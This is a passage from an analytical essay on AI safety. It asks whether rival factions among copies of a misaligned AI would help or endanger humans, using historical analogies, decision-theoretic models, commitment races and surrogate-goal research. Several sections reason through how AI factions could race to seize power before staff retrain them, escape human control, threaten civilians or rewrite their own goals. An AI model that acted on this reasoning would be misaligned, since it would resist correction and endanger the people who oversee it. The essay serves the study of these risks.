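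Barnett's picture also offers some hope, because if people and AIs were thoroughly mixed on both sides, neither side could agree to strip people of everything without losing allies it needed. This would protect people only while they were useful as allies, or while the institutions Barnett has in mind still worked.

### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations in what is now New York State, between the French in Canada and the English at Albany. Both empires wanted their furs, fighters and land. In 1684 the Onondaga leader Otreouti told the governor of New France that his people depended on neither colony. "We have a power to go where we please", he said, according to *Confronting Imperial Expansion*, a chapter of *Iroquoia*, a history of the Haudenosaunee from 1630 to 1783.

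They could not always defend that claim. Another chapter, *The Mourning Wars Come to Haudenosaunee Homelands, 1687–1701*, describes French campaigns that burned the Seneca towns in 1687, three Mohawk communities in 1693 and the Onondaga country in 1696, while their supposed English allies gave little help. The French governor told his king that the 1696 attack was the only way left to prevent a peace between the Haudenosaunee and France's own Indigenous allies, which would have let those allies trade with the English. So France attacked the Haudenosaunee partly because they could draw its allies away.

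In 1701 some Haudenosaunee leaders made peace with the French in Montreal while others renewed the alliance with the English. Under these agreements, which historians call the Grand Settlement, the Haudenosaunee could stay neutral in wars between the two empires and trade with both. More than forty years of relative peace followed, in which they rebuilt their towns.

Their divisions may have helped. Most communities had a faction that favoured the French, one that favoured the English and one that wanted to keep both at a distance. Some historians doubt there was ever a single policy of neutrality, and think the nations' separate ties kept both empires interested. If so, the lesson for humans is less simple than the voting example suggests. Several human groups with different partners might keep both AI factions hopeful, as long as no group betrays the others.

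The Haudenosaunee position weakened before either empire was beaten. In the 1720s the French and the English built trading posts in Haudenosaunee territory, at Niagara and Oswego. Travellers from the west could trade there and no longer needed Haudenosaunee shelter on the road to Albany. During the war of the 1740s, the British also paid individual fighters directly. *Haudenosaunee Communities and Imperial Warfare, 1744–1763*, a later chapter of the same book, reports that a Mohawk war leader called Gingegoe earned 500 pounds for prisoners and scalps in July and August 1747. By comparison, New York set aside 170 pounds in presents for the entire confederacy in 1755. An empire that could hire the men it wanted had less reason to bargain with their leaders. An AI faction that could pay one engineer would likewise have less reason to bargain with the company.

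The Haudenosaunee eventually sided with the English in the Seven Years' War, according to World History Commons' *Analyzing Treaties between the Iroquois Confederacy and the English Colonies*. By the summer of 1760, Montreal was the only important position the French had left. More than 18,000 British troops were closing in on it, and France still had nearly 800 Indigenous fighters around the city. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)* says that the British asked those fighters' chiefs to stay neutral. The British still cared enough about the chiefs' choice to ask, but no longer needed them to change sides. France gave up Canada in 1763. By then Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in America, had cut back the gifts and supplies that Indigenous nations were used to receiving. His own agents warned him that this was inviting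 disaster, and several of the nations went to war with Britain that year.

The Haudenosaunee therefore gained a great deal from the rivalry for several decades and lost most of their leverage when one rival disappeared. This fits Simmel's theory well, although he was thinking of rivals who unite, and in this case one rival defeated the other.

### Tlaxcala and Cortés

Tlaxcala, a city-state at odds with the Aztec empire, sided with the Spanish instead of playing the two off against each other. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the fullest account of this in the debate about AI, though he warns that he is not a historian. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, which was already thinking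 of rebelling, and the two became allies. When the final assault on the capital began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous fighters. The alliance won, but the Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed and took control of their allies as well.

The offer must have looked reasonable to the Tlaxcalans. The Aztecs were the threat they knew, and the Spaniards were few and needed food, shelter and soldiers. But the Spaniards could draw growing strength from across the sea, and once the Aztecs were defeated, they needed Tlaxcala less than Tlaxcala needed them. A faction of 400 copies that promised people safety in return for help against the other 600 might be in Cortés's position, especially if it was improving faster than people could follow.

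Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Both combined force with local alliances. Kokotajlo uses such conquests to argue that an AI with only a small share of the world's resources, and without enormously better technology, could take over the world if it were better at strategy and diplomacy. He expects a takeover to look more like a war between human groups, one of which has AI advisers who end up ruling it, than a war between humans and robots.

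Kokotajlo also noticed that the conquerors were divided. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war in Peru. He asks why no local ruler exploited these divisions, as the Spaniards exploited those of the Aztecs and the Incas. He thinks it was partly because the Spaniards were more cunning, but mostly because they must have been united in the ways that mattered. He expects AIs to be able to conquer the world "while competing fiercely with each other", which directly challenges any plan that relies on conflicts between them.

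The dates in his account suggest that timing was a further reason. Cortés marched to the coast, surprised the force sent to arrest him and absorbed the survivors into his army before the Aztecs could make much use of the split. The Spaniards' civil war in Peru came after they had broken the main rebellion against them.

People disagree about how much we can learn about strategy from the conquests. A reader of the post argued that European diseases, above all smallpox, contributed more to the Spaniards' victories than technology or cunning did, noting that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo added a caveat, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best reply is the Portuguese conquests,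 since neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso.

### Where the comparisons fail

People built the AI and can switch it off for as long as it runs on machines they control. The Haudenosaunee and the Tlaxcalans had no such power over the strangers they were dealing with, and people are in a far stronger position than the Aztecs ever were. We can therefore learn little from the historical cases about the earliest period, when the thousand copies all run in one company's data centre and the staff hardly need a rival faction's help to defeat them.

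In other ways people would be worse off than the Haudenosaunee were. The French and the English were not much cleverer than them, and often knew less about the forests and swamps south of Lake Ontario. In 1684 illness and hunger forced a French army to turn back before it reached the Seneca towns. When a larger army came in 1696, the Onondaga burned their own town and left before it arrived. Factions that could outthink people would make few such mistakes, and if both factions wanted the whole world, people would have nowhere to withdraw to.

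The empires' rivalry also lasted for decades. They fought four wars between 1689 and 1763, according to the Government of Canada's *The Imperial Wars*, and their quarrel began in Europe for reasons unrelated to the Haudenosaunee. Haudenosaunee leaders had time to learn what each empire wanted and which promises it kept. Copies of one model might have split a few weeks earlier over something they could still repair, and they would understand each other far better than the French and British governments did. Simmel thought that likeness could make enemies more destructive, because each knows exactly where the other is vulnerable. Likeness could equally well help the copies see, sooner than either empire did, that the staff were gaining from their quarrel.

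## How a split could make things worse for humans

The rivalry between two empires gave the Haudenosaunee leverage over both, but it also brought French armies to burn their towns. People caught between two AI factions could suffer in the same way. One faction might also hurt people to put pressure on another that cares about them, a danger with fewer historical parallels.

### Collusion and conflict

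*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may get in each other's way (miscoordination). Agents with different goals may end up in conflict, where one could have done better without any other doing worse. Agents may also cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion). Seven conditions make these failures more likely: private information, networks that spread small errors, competitive pressure in training, unstable feedback between agents, lack of trust, goals or abilities that only the group has, and weak security.

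If the copies of a misaligned AI split into factions, conflict may replace collusion, and the remedies for these two problems work against each other. A company that stops the copies from inspecting each other or making binding promises makes it harder for them to plot together, but also harder for them to avoid a war once they have split.

### War damage

A faction that did not care about people would ignore their losses when deciding whether to go to war. If the group of 400 copies and the group of 600 would each lose 10 in a war, each would weigh only its own 10 against what it hoped to win, even if the war would ruin a country. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) therefore distinguish wars that the AIs themselves would regret from wars that only humans would regret.

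If the 600 escaped to a data centre with its own generators, they could attack the electricity grid to stop the 400 and do themselves little harm. But hospitals and water pumps depend on the same grid, and repair crews would face an opponent that could find new flaws faster than the crews could fix the old ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AIs escalate conflicts. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and others, in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models showed some form of escalation, even when they had peaceful options. Those models were much weaker than today's and had nothing of their own at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how two factions would behave.

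### A race to seize power

A united AI can wait for its best moment. Suppose it has a 30% chance of taking over now and would have an 80% chance in a year, but there is a 50% chance that the staff will discover and retrain it first. Waiting gives it a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance, so it waits.

Now suppose the AI has split into factions A and B, each with those same chances, and that whichever moves second gets nothing. If A thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will move during the year, waiting gives A less than a 0.75 × 40% = 30% chance of success, so A should move now. The same reasoning applies to B. If both move at once and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, compared with 40% for the united AI.

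The race could also help people. If the staff had no chance of discovering the AI during the year, a united AI would succeed 80% of the time, and the chance that at least one of two rushed attempts succeeded would be lower. With these numbers, the race leaves people worse off only if the staff would have had more than a 36% chance of catching the AI. A race is therefore most harmful when people would have been likely to catch the AI if they had more time.

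Rivalry would also discourage factions from making themselves trustworthy. Designing a successor whose intentions a rival can check takes time, and Clifton and colleagues think an AI might not bother for fear of falling behind. They add that AIs may be able to start destructive wars well before they can inspect each other. A faction that rushes might also build a successor that shares nobody's aims.

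### People on the enemy's side

A faction at war has a reason to attack the engineers who maintain its rival's servers, whereas a united AI might leave its engineers alone until it could replace them. The 600 could lock the 400's technicians out of the building, frame them for a crime or kill them. A disease would be an especially attractive weapon, because it would harm the rival's helpers without harming any machines.

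Staff who accepted the 400's offer of help would therefore become targets, but staff who stayed neutral might not be safe either. People own things that both factions want, such as chip factories. A faction that could not hold a factory might destroy it to keep it from its rival, killing the people working there.

The factions might also recruit rival groups of people. If the American and Chinese copies of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* became enemies, each could tell its own government that the other was preparing an attack, and might even believe it. The quarrel could then become a war between nuclear-armed countries. Aligning each AI with its own government would not prevent this, because the governments' interests differ. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* treats failed bargaining between AIs, or between teams of people and AIs, as an existential risk that alignment does not sufficiently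 address. It argues that developers are better placed to solve the problem than successor AIs would be, for example by building compatible systems.

### Threats against a faction that cares

Suppose the 400 care about people and the 600 don't. The 600 want servers worth 20 to them, so they threaten to cut off a city's water unless the 400 hand the servers over. Carrying out the threat would cost the 600 5, and they have bound themselves to do it if the 400 refuse. If there is a 25% chance that the 400 will give in, the threat is worth this much to the 600:

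0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 5 = 1.25

So the 600 make the threat, and three times out of four the city loses its water. The threat is worth making whenever the 400 are more than 20% likely to give in. If the 400 did not care about people, they would never give in, and the 600 would have no reason to threaten the city.

The 600 could threaten people directly without any split, but people would have less worth extorting as AIs came to control more of the economy. A powerful faction that cares about people makes threatening them more worthwhile, because it has a great deal it could give up to protect them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Elara-3's dread of human deaths helps two weaker AIs obtain three quarters of space. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann expects the same problem for an AI that has learned what people want, since another AI could threaten it with the worst violations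 of those wishes, such as killing people.

A partly aligned ally can therefore put people in more danger, depending on what it values. Copies that value people's welfare are the easiest to threaten in this way. Copies that simply obey the staff are harder to threaten, although the 600 could threaten the staff into ordering the copies to give in.

The 400 could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If the 600 believed this before making any threats, they would have no reason to make one. If they did not believe it, people would be harmed when the 400 refused to give in. The 400 might also change their own goals so that they no longer cared about people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an advanced AI may have reason to change its goals to become better at bargaining and at resisting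 blackmail. If the 400 did this, the 600 could no longer coerce them by threatening people, but people would have lost their ally.

Spite would make all of this worse, and Clifton and colleagues point out that training can reward it. If a company keeps whichever agents score best relative to the others, an agent gains as much from lowering a rival's score as from raising its own. A spiteful faction might hurt people simply because its rival cared about them.

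### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) explains how agents could end up in a war that all of them wanted to avoid. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they usually give in to threats they believe. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has the advantage.

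His illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. What each agent knows matters more than when it commits, because an agent that has learned of the other's commitment must adapt to it. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has learned or thought very much.

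Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could hope to get. As an invented example, suppose A and B are dividing 100 servers. A can use all of them, but B can use at most 50.

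- Under the Nash solution, each gets 50, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most that each could use.

If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, together they demand about 117 servers, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share. Copies of one model would probably begin with the same idea of fairness, but they could apply it differently. The faction of 600 might divide the servers by number of copies and demand 60%, while the faction of 400 might divide them equally between factions and demand half.

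An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. Each learns of the other's demand only after a delay. Suppose each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will demand only 40%, and that a war would leave each with 10%. Demanding 60% is then worth 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% on average, while demanding 40% guarantees 40%. Both therefore demand 60%, go to war, and end up with 10% each.

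Being able to read each other's code would not stop AIs from making incompatible commitments if each read it too late. Clifton and colleagues think this danger would remain even if AIs could make perfectly believable promises and reveal everything they knew. The AIs could reduce it by agreeing on a second bargaining procedure for when their demands clash. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before a commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own.

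Kokotajlo argues that a very intelligent AI would see the danger coming, but would also see that the other side might commit first while it was still thinking. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI refuse to simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the writer reported a possibly fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the solution would keep a small clash of demands from becoming a disaster. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. It seems most serious for AIs that are good at making binding commitments but still bad at thinking through the consequences.

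Commitments are also dangerous for people because they work best when nobody can cancel them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it to show that such a commitment deters an enemy but leaves little chance to call off a mistake. The 400 likewise could not credibly promise peace to the 600 while staff could retrain the 400 the next day. Both factions might therefore want to escape human control before negotiating, even if one of them meant people no harm.

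### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal, one that nobody really cares about, that a designer gives an AI to make threats harmless when somebody carries them out. Baumann's example is preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it the following year.

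If the 400 cared as much about preventing the platinum sphere as about protecting the city's water, the 600 could threaten to make the sphere instead. As long as both threats took about the same resources to carry out, the 600 would do as well as before, and the 400 would give in just as often. When the 400 refused, the 600 would make the sphere and the city would keep its water.

The 600 would have to believe that the 400 really cared about the sphere. If the sphere were much easier to threaten than the water, the 600 would make more threats, and if it were much harder, they would go back to threatening people. Having several allies adds another problem, because if three factions care about people but have different surrogate goals, a threat against people puts pressure on all three, while a threat against a sphere affects only one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a surrogate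 goal would not want to keep it, since it could remove the goal or protect it with yet another one. Baumann thinks a commitment not to change goals again might solve this.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested surrogate goals on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both equally often. Instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a method with three prompts. The first prompt detects a money-burning threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third gets an answer from a model that never sees the original. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In scenarios that involved burning money but no threat,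 it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% after fine-tuning.

This shows that a model can follow such a rule in short, imaginary scenarios, but not that a rival would believe it. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old by the time of publication. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that a real threat may draw in a third party, while burning money may not. Threats between factions would often draw in a third party, because people whose water was at risk would act.

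Surrogate goals would still leave the 400 poorer whenever they gave in, and would do nothing for people whom the 600 attacked for other reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another device that could prevent some of that damage, in which factions that fail to agree simulate a war and honour its result. But if conflict did less damage, each side might demand more, and the factions would need a way to enforce the simulation's result. The center expects advanced AIs to use devices like these by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a company might sensibly forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval. That rule could stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when nobody was available to approve it.

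### What people would gain from the quarrel

A fight between factions would also have advantages for people. It would delay a takeover, because a faction that needs three months to defeat its rival can't use those months to consolidate control. It might also expose a plot that people had not suspected. Repeated server failures and password changes would prompt an investigation, whereas a united AI would leave fewer such traces.

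Factions would also have to spend resources fighting each other. If half of the thousand copies were doing that, only 500 would be left to act against people, and they would not be working together. People might also get better terms from a losing faction than from a united AI.

These advantages shrink as people lose their leverage, while most of the harms grow as the factions become more powerful. An early split therefore looks much more likely to help people than a late one.

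### Four cases

Whether a split helps also depends on how a united AI would have treated people, and on how evenly matched the factions are.

| Case | If the AI stays united | If it splits | Does the split help people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI would kill everyone | People survive only if they stop it | War could also kill everyone, but one faction might expose the plot or need people's help | Yes, almost always |
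| The AI would spare people | People lose control but live | People might keep control, but war or threats could kill those the AI would have spared | Usually not, unless life under the AI would be bad |
| The factions are evenly matched | The AI attacks when it is ready | The fight is long and people's help may decide it, but the factions have strong reasons to race and to draw people in | Yes while people control the machines, but doubtful later |
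| One faction is clearly stronger | The AI attacks when it is ready | The fight is short, and the weaker faction may sell what it knows before it loses | A little, mostly through information |

Whether people are killed or spared matters most. Suppose a united AI would take control 80% of the time. If it split, people would keep control 40% of the time, a faction would take control 40%, and a war would kill everyone in the other 20%. Let human control be worth 1, extinction 0 and life under the AI v.

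- United: 0.2 + 0.8v
- Split: 0.4 + 0.4v

The split is better if v is below 0.5. If the AI would kill everyone, v is 0, so the split is worth 0.4 and unity is worth 0.2. If the AI would treat people very well, v might be 0.9, which makes the split worth 0.76 and unity 0.92. Greenblatt's guess that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover suggests a fairly low v, which favours a split if the other numbers are roughly right.

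### Is any split better than unity?

Welcoming any split, as some people would, makes sense only if a united misaligned AI is certain to win and kill everyone, and if extinction is the worst possible outcome. In that case, a split could hardly make things worse. But humans aren't certain to lose while they can still switch off the machines.

People who worry about extreme suffering reject that second assumption. A faction trying to pressure a rival that cares about people has a reason to threaten the worst thing it can do to them. It might threaten to keep a great many people alive in pain rather than kill them, since the dead give it no further leverage. Baumann proposed surrogate goals mainly to prevent threats like this from being carried out. Kokotajlo worries about an AI with good values that gets into fights with others, and writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead."

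Using the same invented numbers, suppose the AI would kill everyone if it won, and that 1 percentage point of the 20% chance of a ruinous war leads to an outcome worse than extinction. If extinction is worth 0, human control 1 and the worse outcome −u, the split is worth 0.4 − 0.01u and unity is worth 0.2. The split is therefore better unless u is more than 20, meaning the worse outcome is more than 20 times as far below extinction as human control is above it. Some people do think it is that bad, and more people would prefer unity if that outcome were more likely.

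If neither faction cares about people, neither gains anything from tormenting them to influence the other. An outcome worse than extinction is therefore mainly a danger when one faction cares about people and the other doesn't. Baumann notes that a threat depends on what the threatener believes about its target's goals. An ally that kept its sympathy for people secret would attract few threats of this kind, but it would have a harder time convincing people that it was on their side.
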